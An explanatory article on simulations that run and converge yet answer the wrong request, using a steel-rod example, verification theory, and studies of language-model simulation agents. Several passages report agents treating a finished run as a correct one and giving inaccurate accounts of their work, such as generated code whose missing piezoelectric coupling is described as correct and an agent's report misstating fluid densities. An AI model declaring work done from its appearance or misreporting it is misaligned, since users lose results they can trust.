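# Simulations that run correctly but do not answer the request: semantic misalignment and how to validate against it

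## What a simulation's numerical checks test, and why they cannot test the request

A computer simulation is a program that calculates how a system would behave, usually by solving equations that describe it. Engineers simulate the air around a wing, chemists simulate the motion of a protein, and planners simulate the queue at a hospital. People use simulations partly because some systems can't be tested directly. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002), a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, mentions the catastrophic failure of a nuclear plant's containment building and a fire spreading through an office tower. In such cases, people may have to decide whether to believe a simulation's result without any measurements to compare it with.

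A good deal of numerical analysis exists to catch errors in how a computer solves a simulation's equations. But the computer can solve the equations very well even when they describe something other than what the user asked about. This is an example of semantic misalignment, in which a simulation runs and is consistent with itself but models or reports something other than what the user required. The failure is silent, meaning that the wrong result comes with no error message or other warning.

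People have always been able to mistake a simulation that runs for one that answers their question. The problem has grown with simulation agents, language-model systems that write, run and repair simulations from a plain-language request. An agent needs some signal to stop repairing, and the easiest to obtain is a run that finishes without errors. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four such systems, for mechanics, fluid flow, radiation transport and coupled physics, as all treating a successful run as a correct one. That may be too sweeping, since *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists requirement checks in the evaluation of one of the four, the fluid-flow agent MetaOpenFOAM. Even so, the first paper is right that an input file can run, build its mesh and converge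 while encoding equations the user did not intend.

### From the request to the reported number

Suppose an engineer wants to know how warm the middle of a steel rod is and how much heat flows along it. The rod is one metre long and runs from a plate at 100 °C to a plate at 0 °C.

The requirement is what the engineer needs the simulation to represent and report, whether or not the request states it in full. Here it includes two unwritten conditions, that the sides of the rod lose no heat and that the engineer wants the steady state, not the first minute after contact. The specification states the whole requirement in writing, and a person or agent builds the simulation from it. It would give the length, the two end temperatures, the insulated sides, the steady state, the two quantities to report, and the conductivity of the steel, 50 W/(m K). Conductivity is the number of watts of heat that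 cross each square metre for every degree per metre of temperature slope.

The specification then becomes an equation with conditions:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\left(k\,\frac{dT}{dx}\right)=0,\qquad T(0)=100,\qquad T(1)=0.$$

The two end temperatures are boundary conditions, which are values or fluxes imposed at the edges of the modelled region. A problem that changes over time would also need initial conditions, which describe its starting state. This problem can be solved by hand. The temperature falls in a straight line, $T(x)=100(1-x)$, so the midpoint is at 50 °C and the heat flux is $q=-k\,dT/dx=50\times100=5{,}000$ W/m².

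Most real problems have no such solution, so a computer takes over. An input file names the equation, the conditions and the material data, and it divides the rod into a mesh of points a distance $h$ apart. The solver replaces the derivative with differences between neighbouring points and gets one equation for each interior point:

$$k\,\frac{T_{i-1}-2T_i+T_{i+1}}{h^2}=0.$$

It solves these discretised equations, usually by improving a guess over many iterations. A final script picks out the quantity of interest, the number or curve the user wants.

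Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, describes the same chain with fewer links: a problem entity (the system or situation to model), a conceptual model (its mathematical or logical representation), and a computerized model (the conceptual model as a program). The longer version is useful because the requirement can be lost at any link. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists recurring failures of language models writing simulation inputs, including the combination of individually valid components into a setup that differs from the request. The requirement can also be lost at the final link, when a script takes the wrong quantity from a correct simulation. If the engineer wanted the total heat flow through a rod with a cross-section of one square centimetre, the answer is half a watt. A script that prints "heat flow: 5,000" has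 instead reported the flux, which is the heat flow per square metre.

### What each check examines

The easiest check is whether the program finished. By convention, a program returns zero when it exits normally, and a log without error messages adds a little more evidence. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call this kind of test an implicit oracle. It relies on general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always a fault, so it needs neither a specification nor any understanding of the field. It therefore works on almost any program, but it cannot check anything specific to the field, such as whether a simulation models wind correctly.

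The residual is the amount by which a computed solution fails to satisfy the discretised equations that the solver was given. In the difference equation above, it is whatever remains on the left-hand side at a point after substituting the current temperatures. For steady problems, Oberkampf and Trucano recommend combining the residuals over the whole region into one number and iterating until it falls by five or six orders of magnitude. They consider this more reliable than waiting for the solution to stop changing between iterations, since a slowly converging method changes little at each step even when it is far from the answer. Problems that evolve in time are more sensitive to iteration errors, because small errors add up from one time step to the next.

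A tiny residual means that the numbers fit the discretised equations. Those equations may still be a poor stand-in for the originals if the mesh is coarse, which is why Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, keeps residual accuracy apart from discretisation accuracy. The test for the latter is to refine the mesh and see what happens. If the exact solution is smooth and the mesh already fine enough, the error shrinks roughly as $h^p$, where $p$ is the order of the method. Three meshes with a constant refinement ratio $r$ then give an observed order,

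$$\tilde p=\frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{u_3-u_2}{u_2-u_1}\right)}{\ln r},$$

with $u_1$ from the finest mesh and $u_3$ from the coarsest. Say the quantity is a drag coefficient, each mesh is twice as fine as the last, and the results are 1.2400, 1.2100 and 1.2025. The differences shrink by a factor of four, so the observed order is 2. Richardson extrapolation, which assumes that the pattern continues down to zero spacing, gives 1.2000. The Grid Convergence Index, a common way to report such studies, puts error estimates from different refinement ratios on the same scale. Time steps get the same treatment.

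This is real evidence, but analysts often claim it too early. Oberkampf and Trucano complain that analysts use the method without showing that its assumptions hold for their problem and for the variable they care about. Different quantities converge at different rates, and the heat flux at a surface typically needs a much finer mesh than the total lift on the same body. If the analyst does everything properly, the 1.2000 is an excellent estimate of the drag coefficient for whatever shape and speed the input file describes.

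Conservation and bounds checks test whether a simulation's results obey physical constraints. What flows into a region must flow out or accumulate, a concentration cannot be negative, and a fraction must lie between 0 and 1. These checks catch many numerical errors, but a wrong reactor model described in *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) passed them. It converged, kept its surface coverage between 0 and 1, and balanced its mass almost to machine precision.

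All of these checks, apart from the exit status, share a standard of correctness, and the definition of numerical error shows what it is. Oberkampf and Trucano write it as

$$E=u_{\text{exact}}-u_{\text{discrete}},$$

where $u_{\text{exact}}$ is the exact solution of the conceptual model's equations for a given set of initial and boundary conditions, and $u_{\text{discrete}}$ is what the computer produced for the same equations and the same conditions. Put a wrong condition into the file and both terms change together. $E$ can go to zero as nicely as before.

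The review classifies input mistakes, along with programming and compiler errors, as "unacknowledged errors", meaning blunders that nobody has noticed. According to the review, there is no straightforward way to estimate or bound them. So the verification literature has never claimed that residuals would detect a mistyped boundary condition. It leaves these mistakes to software quality work (reviews, inspections, and tests on problems with known answers).

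Oberkampf and Trucano report a study by Hatton of more than 100 scientific codes in regular use, which found about 8 serious faults per 1,000 lines of C and about 12 per 1,000 lines of Fortran. In one application area, nine programs that implemented the same published algorithm in the same language and used the same input data agreed with each other to only one or two significant figures. Hatton counted faults in code rather than misread requests, but in both cases the program runs and gives a moderately wrong answer.

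### Three runs of the same rod

The engineer's file could contain a mistake. In one version, the cold end is insulated instead of fixed at 0 °C. This mistake is easy to make because many finite-element programs insulate any boundary the file does not mention by default. The condition at that end changes from $T=0$ to $dT/dx=0$, so the straight-line temperature profile must be flat, and the whole rod is at 100 °C with no heat flowing. In another version, the conductivity is 5 instead of 50.

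| Input file | Midpoint temperature | Heat flux | Residual | Flux in minus flux out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As required | 50 °C | 5,000 W/m² | 0 | 0 |
| Cold end insulated | 100 °C | 0 W/m² | 0 | 0 |
| Conductivity of 5 | 50 °C | 500 W/m² | 0 | 0 |

The values in the last two columns are zero to within rounding error. All three runs exit normally and keep every temperature between 0 and 100 °C, as expected for a rod with no internal heat source. A mesh study reveals no problem either, because a straight line satisfies the difference equations exactly on any mesh, so halving the spacing changes no temperature.

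The conductivity mistake is the harder of the two to detect. A constant $k$ multiplies the whole equation, so it cancels, and a colour plot of the temperature field looks identical in the faulty and correct runs. Somebody who compares the midpoint temperature with theory gets the expected 50 °C and may well stop there, even though the heat flux is ten times too small. The file is fine if the engineer wants only the midpoint temperature, but wrong if they want the heat flux. Sargent gives the general rule that a model used to answer several questions needs its validity determined for each of them.

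Each faulty file would be correct for a different request. The second models a rod whose far end is thickly insulated, and the third models a rod made of a poorly conducting ceramic.

### Verification, validation and conformity

Simulation specialists distinguish verification from validation, but neither term quite covers whether a simulation answers the request. Verification means showing that the solver solves the given equations correctly. Validation means showing that the model represents the intended system well enough for the intended use. Oberkampf and Trucano call verification mainly a matter of mathematics and validation mainly a matter of physics, and they point out that verification does not require the conceptual model to have any relationship to the real world. The insulated rod simulation therefore passes verification.

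Whether the simulation passes validation depends on which rod the measurements come from. It will agree well with measurements on a rod that really has an insulated end, and fail only against the engineer's own rod. The definition of validation that Oberkampf and Trucano take from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics allows for this, since it requires assessing a model "from the perspective of the intended uses". That phrase is crucial for semantic misalignment, because a validation study that shows good agreement for a similar system or another quantity does not test whether the simulation answers the engineer's question.

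The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers has an older, blunter definition of validation, which is testing a program to ensure "compliance with specific requirements". Oberkampf and Trucano find this not particularly useful by itself, since the requirements are in some other document. That objection is reasonable for their purpose, comparing flow calculations with wind tunnels, but the definition is a better fit for an agent that works from a one-paragraph request. Meeting a requirement is different from agreeing with nature. For example, a lecturer who wants the textbook rod needs a simulation in which no heat is lost from the sides, and no laboratory rod would quite match it.

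Song and colleagues argue that traditional verification and validation starts too late because it assumes that the input file already encodes the correct equations. This criticism is accurate for residuals and mesh studies, but less fair to Sargent's scheme, which includes steps for checking that the conceptual model is reasonable for its purpose and then that the program implements it. However, these steps need a conceptual model that somebody wrote down separately, and an agent that goes straight from a sentence to an input file may leave no such model to compare the file with.

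Sargent usually prefers to have the users decide whether a model is valid, or an independent third party for large projects, though the development team often decides this itself. He also recommends settling the output variables of interest and their acceptable accuracy before development starts, or very early in it. An agent that writes the simulation file, runs it and then declares the job done follows neither recommendation.

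### The argument, and the missing oracle

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. The difficulty of getting one, known as the test-oracle problem, is acute in simulation because people mostly simulate things when they do not know the answer. The literature review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) notes that perfect oracles are often unavailable for scientific programs.

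Barr and colleagues formalise the idea. Let $D(a)$ be the verdict of a practical oracle on a test $a$, and $G(a)$ the verdict of the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. $D$ is sound if $D(a)\Rightarrow G(a)$, meaning it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if $G(a)\Rightarrow D(a)$, meaning it accepts all correct behaviour.

For a simulation, the ground truth depends on what the user required. Let $r$ be the requirement, $x$ the input file and $y$ the output. Then $G(r,x,y)$ is true when the result meets the requirement. A numerical check is a function $C(x,y)$ that does not take $r$ as an argument.

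Now take one file and two requirements such that

$$G(r_1,x,y)=\text{true},\qquad G(r_2,x,y)=\text{false}.$$

In the insulated rod example, $r_1$ is the request from the engineer whose rod has an insulated end, and $r_2$ is the request from the engineer with the cold plate. $C(x,y)$ has the same value for both requests, so a pass wrongly accepts the result for $r_2$, and a fail wrongly rejects it for $r_1$. No choice of $C$ is right in both cases, so a pass cannot confirm that the file meets either requirement.

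Better numerics do not change this. A mesh study runs several files instead of one, but it produces the extra files from $x$ by a rule (halve the spacing) in which $r$ plays no part. A hundred checks joined together are still a function of $x$ and $y$. In terms of probability, once the file and its output are fixed, the chance of a pass is the same under both requirements, and so

$$\frac{P(r_1\mid x,y,\text{pass})}{P(r_2\mid x,y,\text{pass})}=\frac{P(r_1\mid x,y)}{P(r_2\mid x,y)}.$$

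Someone who was unsure which rod the engineer meant should be exactly as unsure after seeing the residuals.

A plausibility check relies on a guess about what users generally want, which amounts to a weak requirement applied to everybody. For example, a script might reject a conductivity of 5,000 because no ordinary metal comes near it. This helps catch absurd values, but a conductivity of 5 passes because many real materials have it, even if it is wrong for the material the user requested.

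Metamorphic testing tries to avoid the need for an oracle by checking whether two outputs are related as expected, rather than whether one output is right. If the hot plate goes from 100 °C to 200 °C while the cold one stays at zero, the flux should double. All three files pass this test. The flux goes from 5,000 to 10,000 W/m² in the correct file, from 500 to 1,000 in the low-conductivity file, and from zero to zero in the insulated file, which passes because twice zero is zero. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) notes that the method misses an error when the first output is already wrong and the later ones vary from it in the expected way. Another relation might catch the insulated end, such as the requirement that a warmer cold plate warm the middle of the rod, but a tester would choose that relation only after reading that there is a cold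 plate.

Barr and colleagues observe that when no artefact can provide information about whether an output is correct, the last source is a person who knows the informal expectations. Automated agents are largely meant to work without that person.

### Where the argument stops

Numerical checks are still necessary. In the terms above, they are unsound as tests of the request but close to complete, since a result that properly answers the question will normally pass them. A failure therefore counts against the result whatever the request was. *CFD Forge* (2026) describes a fluid dynamics run that completed with a fairly stable mean drag, although the forces and the wake showed that a sideways motion in the flow was still growing. A later check for statistically steady flow, which anyone who wanted the settled drag would need, prevented the run from being accepted.

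Convergence thresholds are conventions, so a residual that stalls after falling four orders of magnitude instead of five may be good enough for a rough estimate.

Numerical checks also catch some misread requests by luck. If the faulty file had insulated both ends of the rod, the equations would not have determined the temperature, and many solvers would have stopped with an error. Mistakes that leave the problem well-posed are more dangerous because they don't cause such errors, and an agent's repair loop is designed to reach a well-posed problem, whether or not it is the one requested.

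The argument's other limit, which matters more in practice, is that it covers only checks that do not contain $r$, and an automated check can contain it. Song and colleagues built one for MOOSE, a finite-element program whose input files are structured enough for software to reconstruct the equations from them. Their tool compares the reconstructed equations, conditions and coefficients with a written statement of the intended physics. For the rod, such a check would find an insulated end where the statement has a fixed temperature, and a 5 where it has a 50, without running the simulation. In their tests, repair guided by execution alone left about 40 per cent of cases runnable but wrong. They say that their score does not certify the mesh or the convergence, so it complements the numerical checks but cannot replace them.

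Qu and colleagues do something similar for simulations of wind in cities. Each task comes with a contract that lists what may vary, what must stay fixed and what the agent has to deliver. A separate scorer then recomputes the reported values from the raw output. Their baseline agent earned credit on this test in only 6 of 30 tasks, although 28 got full marks for structure.

Comparing the inputs with the requirement and comparing the outputs with a known answer are different tests, and both are worth doing. Suppose the rod's file has two mistakes, a conductivity of 5 and a length of 0.1 m. The flux is then $5\times100/0.1=5{,}000$ W/m² and the midpoint is at 50 °C. Both results match the theoretical values for the requested rod, even though the file describes a short ceramic one. Oberkampf and Trucano warn that errors can cancel in this way and make a solution appear validated. Only comparing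 the file with the specification would reveal these two mistakes.

That comparison depends on where the specification came from. When Song and colleagues' tool runs outside their benchmark, a language model extracts the statement of intended physics from the user's prompt. If the model records the cold plate as an insulated end, the statement and the file will agree, and the check will pass a simulation in which the whole rod is at 100 °C.

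## Requests that change meaning before the solver starts

A simulation can go wrong before anyone writes an input file. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) describes a simulated hospital department where robots sort surgical instruments. The operator wanted one of the four lines to handle everything except scissors first. A language model translated this into first-come, first-served, and the simulation results then showed zero deviation from the priority rule. Comparing the input file with the specification would not have revealed the mistake, because the specification already contained it.

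### Zero deviation from the wrong rule

Ko and Lin's system includes a digital twin, a simulation in which operators can test changes to a production line before touching the equipment. A language model first sorts the operator's request by type and fills in a form with the operator's identity, the reason, the affected lines and the change. If a field is missing or invalid, the system should ask about it or refuse. Otherwise, it uses the confirmed requirement and the current state of the lines to generate three candidate strategies. These may differ in some settings but must keep the operator's lines, instruments and throughput limits. The system converts each candidate into a scenario and simulates that scenario. It then discards candidates that break a mandatory constraint or lack complete evidence, ranks the rest by throughput, and shows the best one to the operator, who decides whether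 to adopt it.

The priority metric missed the mistake because it tests whether the robot followed the scenario's rule, and a robot that does so perfectly scores zero errors whatever the rule is. Suppose four instruments are waiting, having arrived in the order scissors, forceps, scissors, clamp, and a first-come, first-served robot handles them in that order. If the metric counts pairs of instruments handled in the wrong order, the robot scores zero out of six against the scenario's rule but three out of six against the operator's rule, which puts the forceps and the clamp first.

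The system eventually rejected the candidates, but only because their throughput was too low, a reason unrelated to scissors. If their throughput had been higher, the operator might have received a recommendation with a perfect priority score. The misdirected simulation took 129 seconds, about as long as the ones that led to valid recommendations.

Ko and Lin found the error by going back to the original request. A well-formed output proves little. In their review of 30 test cases, all 12 outputs they checked for structure passed, but 13 of the 27 cases they checked for meaning failed. Many of those were questions to the system rather than simulations. One request that set a throughput target for "line -2" also passed validation, and it went no further only because the test script cancelled it.

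They also gave three language models the same request, three times each. It asked for a simulation of all four lines and set a throughput target for line 1. All nine outputs met the structural requirements, but only two, both from Qwen, passed strict semantic checking. Gemma applied the target to all four lines every time, and Qwen did so once. Llama asked for more information all three times, which counted as a failure because the request was already complete. The four misreadings are more worrying than Llama's questions, because a wrong simulation is a much bigger problem than an unnecessary question. The models were fairly small and ran on the researchers' own server, and one request can't establish a failure rate.

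### One sentence about a crack

The scissors request contained the rule the operator wanted, but many requests leave out most of what a simulation needs, and the agent has to get it elsewhere.

Park, Moon and Ryu present MCP-SIM, a simulation agent for finite-element problems, in *A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent Framework for Language-Based Physics Simulation and Explanation*. Their hardest test prompt was "simulate crack propagation in a square domain with a central circle." MCP-SIM chose a two-dimensional square with a hole, a fixed bottom edge, a top edge pulled upwards by 5 per cent, a set of material constants, and a phase-field model. A phase-field model represents a crack as a narrow band of damaged material. These choices are sensible, but the prompt fits others equally well. The circle could be a hard inclusion instead of a hole, and the load could compress the square instead of stretching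 it.

Despite its name, MCP-SIM's Input Clarifier infers missing details without asking the user. MCP-SIM stores these guesses in shared memory as the "canonical problem specification", and the other components work from them.

Park and colleagues report that MCP-SIM solved all 12 of their test tasks, with residuals below $10^{-6}$. They also added its parts one at a time:

| System | Tasks solved out of 12 |
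|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing the code in one attempt | 6 |
| With the Input Clarifier | 8 |
| With error diagnosis as well | 10 |
| Full system, with shared memory and an orchestrator | 12 |

The preprint gives no criterion for "solved" beyond a run that finishes, converges and looks physically plausible. The two extra tasks solved with the Input Clarifier therefore show that its guesses made more requests runnable, but not that the guesses were right. Only the crack task is compared with an outside result, a simulation in the commercial program Abaqus, and the cracks grow in a similar pattern in both.

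The generated code gives a reason to want a stricter criterion. One of the 12 tasks was piezoelectric deformation, in which a voltage changes the shape of a material. The stress in such a material has a part that comes from strain and a part that comes from the electric field. In the code printed in the supplement by Park and Ryu, the mechanical equation contains only the strain part:

$$\int C\,\varepsilon(u):\varepsilon(v)\,dx=0.$$

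Here $u$ is the displacement, $\varepsilon$ the strain, $C$ the stiffness and $v$ a test function. The voltage does not appear, so changing it from 1,000 volts to zero would not change the plate's shape. All the deformation comes from a displacement the code imposes on the plate's right-hand edge. The supplement nevertheless describes the coupling terms as correct.

The preprint claimed "100% success". The abstract of the published version, *A self-correcting multi-agent LLM framework for language-based physics simulation and explanation* (2026), has a more careful claim, that the system solved every case "under the specific metrics defined in this study". The summary page *Self-Correcting Multi-Agent LLM for Physics Simulation* reproduces this abstract.

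MCP-SIM ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so its scores are now mostly of historical interest. Stronger models will get more simulations to run, but a count of plausible runs would still not measure whether they match the request. *Using large language models for enhancing accessibility for Monte Carlo photon transport* measures this directly, also with GPT-4o. It describes a system that translates requests into a fixed input format for simulating light in tissue and similar materials, and reports 98 per cent accuracy for the resulting configurations.

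### Defaults that no log records

An agent could record every assumption it makes so that the user can object. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) built this into JutulGPT, an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulates flow through underground rock. Their experiment shows how an assumption can still go unrecorded.

The user asked for a model of an oil reservoir in which four wells inject water and three produce oil over ten years. The request told the agent, JutulGPT, to ask about important decisions and to state all its assumptions. JutulGPT asked about porosity, viscosity, initial conditions, the details of the wells and other things, and it proposed a default with a short justification for each. The questions were useful. For example, the user replaced the constant porosity JutulGPT had suggested with a random distribution.

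Neither of them discussed whether the fluids were compressible. The agent's code called a function that made them slightly compressible by default, so the agent never treated this as a decision and it never appeared in the log. When JutulGPT later wrote a technical report on the model, it left out the relationship between density and pressure.

Lie and colleagues then asked a fresh agent to rebuild the simulation from the report. This agent noticed the gap and chose incompressible fluids. Both models ran successfully, but the water moved differently. The input densities apply at a pressure of 1 bar, while the reservoir is at almost 90 bar. In the original model, the oil became denser under pressure, which brought its density closer to that of water, so the water sank only weakly. In the rebuilt model, the full density difference remained, and the water quickly ran under the oil along the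 permeable bottom layer.

Lie and colleagues treat a completed run as a certificate of physical validity, since their simulator finishes only if it has conserved mass and converged. Both models ran to completion, so completion doesn't show which one the user asked for.

A reviewer could question the second agent's choice because it appears as two lines of code, whereas the original default did not appear in the code at all. An agent's description of its own work can also be wrong as well as incomplete. For example, JutulGPT's short, journal-style description of the original model stated that the fluids had constant densities. An agent that rebuilt the model from this description also moved the producing wells and changed the shape of the reservoir, which in turn changed the amount of water injected.

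People also leave out such details. Lie and colleagues cite a comparison in which 18 teams simulated the same carbon dioxide storage problem from an unusually detailed description. The teams' unreported setup choices affected the results at least as much as their documented computational choices.

### When every answer agrees

Another way to check whether a request is ambiguous is to give it to a model several times and compare the answers. If they differ, the request was probably unclear. But Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that matching answers often don't mean the request was clear.

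Richter and Papadakis worked with short Python programming tasks. One asked for the maximum value in a list that contains whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of either kind, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number. Richter and Papadakis call this detrimental semantic collapse: the description allows several programs, but every sample behaves in the same wrong way. A user who sees only the samples can't distinguish this from agreement on the right program.

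In one study, researchers made the descriptions in a standard set of tasks ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and sampled ten programs for each. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically in 50 to 73 per cent of tasks. They behaved identically but were wrong in 23 to 55 per cent of the altered tasks, compared with 10 to 11 per cent of the originals. Some of these errors reflect the difficulty of the task rather than misreading, because a model may also fail in the same way each time on a hard task. On a set of competition problems, identical wrong programs were already common with the original descriptions, and removing details barely changed the rate.

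More samples help, but slowly. If a model gives some other reading with probability $\epsilon$ on each attempt, the chance that $k$ attempts all miss it is $(1-\epsilon)^k$. To bring this down to $\delta$ requires

$$k\geq\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, ten matching answers rule out only alternatives that the model would produce more than about a quarter of the time. Ruling out an alternative that it would produce 1 per cent of the time takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would raise the cost of one set of 378 tasks from $1.30 to more than $391.

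Even then, the calculation covers only readings the model might produce, so if the model never produces the one the user intended, no number of samples will reveal the problem. For example, the three attempts in which Gemma applied a single line's target to all four lines agreed perfectly with each other.

Comparing simulation results also cannot distinguish readings that give the same immediate answer, as when the two conductivities of the steel rod gave the same midpoint temperature. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) calls this problem latent ambiguity.

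### A guaranteed bound on the wrong problem

Some systems check more than residuals and calculate an upper limit on the error in the result. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes one in which a language model first turns the request into a specification that lists the region, equations, boundary conditions, initial conditions, quantities to report and tolerance. A component called the Judge then checks that the problem has a unique, stable solution and that the numerical method converges to it. After the run, the Judge audits the result. Yang, who founded the company that develops the system, reports that the Judge reduced silent failures from 42 per cent to 1.5 per cent over 134 test cases.

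Let $F(s)$ be the exact solution for the specification $s$ that the model wrote, $F(s^*)$ the solution for the specification that matches the requirement, and $\hat{x}$ the computed answer. Then

$$\|\hat{x}-F(s^*)\|\leq\|\hat{x}-F(s)\|+\|F(s)-F(s^*)\|.$$

The guarantee limits the first term on the right. The second term is the error caused by the misreading, and it can be any size. For the rod with the insulated end, the first term is zero and the second is 50 °C at the midpoint. A certificate that the midpoint temperature is accurate to 0.1 °C would be valid for the insulated rod but useless to the engineer.

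Yang acknowledges that the bound depends on a correct specification, and tested this with 20 deliberately ambiguous or incomplete requests. The model wrote incorrect equations for four. Yang says in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it caught 75 per cent. The Judge caught errors by finding inconsistent units or unphysical parameters, neither of which is present with an insulated end.

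The better evidence comes from 72 tasks submitted by 12 outside scientists who had already solved the problems. The system succeeded on 64 of them (89 per cent), compared with 53 per cent without the Judge. The scientists could probably have noticed a serious misreading by comparing the results with their own answers, which someone using the system on a new problem cannot do.

### The value and cost of asking

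Resolving any of these failures requires knowing what the user intended, and the obvious way to find out is to ask. Models often have the knowledge needed to ask well. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) examines models that translate questions into database queries. When a question had several meanings, the models could correctly compute about half to two-thirds of the interpretations they had left out when asked for them explicitly. Even when a model answered every unambiguous version correctly, it gave all the interpretations of the ambiguous question in only 12 to 28 per cent of cases.

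Stating an assumption in a request can settle how a model interprets the request. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5 on 20 flawed beam problems. The original wording omitted the rule that the beam yields in the weaker of two sections meeting at a support, and 11 of the answers used the stronger section. After the researchers added the rule, none did. The model still accepted 15 of the 20 flawed problems, so a clear request does not ensure that a model will notice when the problem is impossible.

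It is hard to decide when to ask and what to ask about. In one of Richter and Papadakis's experiments, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question only when its sampled programs disagreed, and another model played the user. Its success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36 to 51 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the original descriptions. But in 23 per cent of the ambiguous tasks, the sampled programs agreed on a wrong program, so the model asked nothing. After one round of questions, this share rose to 37 per cent. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about empty lists, and the answer makes the programs agree but leaves them wrong.

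When an operator mentioned "unicorn clamps", which do not exist, Ko and Lin's system made a similar mistake by asking which lines the operator meant.

Asking too many questions also causes problems. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) catalogues needless questions about requests for data and charts, such as those that reopen a settled point in different words or ask the user to confirm something the model has already inferred correctly. A user who gets 20 of these may start agreeing without reading them. Ko and Lin's timings suggest that one good question is still worth the interruption. Their system took 13 seconds on average to give a first response and about ten minutes to complete the whole process, not counting the time people spend reading and thinking.

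An assumption log avoids interrupting the user, but it helps only if somebody reads it and it contains the assumption that matters. Lie and colleagues propose that the agent keep a checklist of everything a configuration leaves to defaults, then log each item or ask the user to confirm it. This would have revealed the compressible fluids. The fluid-flow agent EasyFoam is stricter and blocks a run until assumptions are resolved.

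A full checklist for a large simulator could be very long, so an agent would need a way to choose which items to ask about. It could vary each default within a reasonable range and see how much the quantity of interest changes. Lie and colleagues' simulator can already calculate how sensitive its results are to almost any numerical parameter, although they have not used this to choose questions. In the reservoir example, this method could have put compressibility near the top of the list. It would help less in the scissors example, where the priority rule was an explicit part of the request. Telling the operator there, before the run, that line 1 would handle instruments in order of arrival would have given them a chance to object.

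## Finite-element input files that run but encode the wrong equations

An agent can get the problem wrong even when the request specifies it completely. Song and colleagues tested this with MooseBench, a set of 220 requests that state the geometry, the boundary and initial conditions, the material values, and whether the problem changes over time. Language models still wrote many input files that ran but solved a different problem.

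The files are for MOOSE, a finite-element program that divides a region into small elements and solves the equations across them. Engineers use it for heat conduction, solid mechanics, flow through rock and much else. The reactor model whose mass balanced almost to machine precision also used MOOSE.

### How a file becomes an equation

A MOOSE file is a list of objects and their settings. Each kernel object adds a term to the equations, boundary-condition objects fix what happens at the edges, and material objects supply values such as conductivity. For the steel rod, these parts of the file would determine the physics:

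```
[Kernels]
  [conduction]
    type = HeatConduction
    variable = T
  []
[]
[BCs]
  [hot_end]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = T
    boundary = left
    value = 100
  []
  [cold_end]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = T
    boundary = right
    value = 0
  []
[]
[Materials]
  [steel]
    type = GenericConstantMaterial
    prop_names = thermal_conductivity
    prop_values = 50
  []
[]
```

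"DirichletBC" is the name for a boundary condition that fixes a value. To get from these objects to the mathematics, multiply the rod's equation by a smooth function $\psi$, called a test function, and integrate along the rod. Integration by parts then gives the weak form of the equation:

$$\int_0^1 k\,\frac{dT}{dx}\,\frac{d\psi}{dx}\,dx-\left[\psi\,k\,\frac{dT}{dx}\right]_0^1=0.$$

Finite-element programs solve this version. The conduction kernel supplies the integral, and the boundary-condition objects handle the bracket, which contains the heat flux at the two ends. If the file has no object for the cold end, the program omits that end's flux term. This is equivalent to setting the flux there to zero, so the simulation treats the cold end as insulated.

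Other kernels work the same way. For a rod still warming up, a time-derivative kernel adds $\rho c_p\,\partial T/\partial t$ multiplied by $\psi$, where $\rho$ is the density and $c_p$ the heat capacity. A heat-source kernel adds a term for heat generated inside the material.

Song and colleagues' tool reverses this process. It looks up each kernel in a table and records the variable, term type and coefficient. It then records the boundary conditions, initial conditions and materials, and whether the calculation is steady or time-dependent. The tool lists any kernel missing from the table as unresolved. The table covers 762 of the 766 kernel terms in MooseBench's reference files.

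The tool records everything it found in a structured list called a physics contract, then compares it with a second contract that lists the intended physics. In the benchmark, the second contract comes from an expert's input file for the same request.

Song and colleagues built trial versions for four other simulation languages. They note that OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid-flow program, does not expose its equations in this form and would need a different approach.

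### The Intent Fidelity Score

The comparison produces a list of violations and a single number, the Intent Fidelity Score. The tool turns the intended contract into checkpoints, each with a weight $w_j$, and calculates

$$\text{IFS}=1-\frac{\sum_j w_j f_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $f_j$ is 1 if checkpoint $j$ fails and 0 if it passes. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4 because it changes the type of equation. A wrong main term has a weight of 3, a wrong type of boundary or initial condition 2, a wrong value 1, and a missing source 0.7. Coefficients may differ from the reference by up to 10 per cent.

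A simplified contract for the steady rod has one checkpoint per item, weighted 3 for the conduction term, 2 for each end and 1 for the conductivity, for a total of 8. If the input file insulates the cold end, it loses that end's 2 points and scores $1-2/8=0.75$. If the engineer wants to simulate the rod's first minute instead, the contract also needs a time derivative (4) and an initial temperature (2), for a total of 14.

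| Mistake | Score for the steady rod | Score for the first minute |
|---|---|---|
| Cold end insulated | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Conductivity of 5 instead of 50 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Time derivative missing | not applicable | 0.71 |

Song and colleagues count a file as good if it runs and scores at least 0.85. In this example, the file with the insulated end fails for the steady rod but passes for the simulation of the first minute, only because the second contract is longer. Each mistake lowers a weighted average less as the problem grows, and the largest MooseBench case has ten kernels and three variables.

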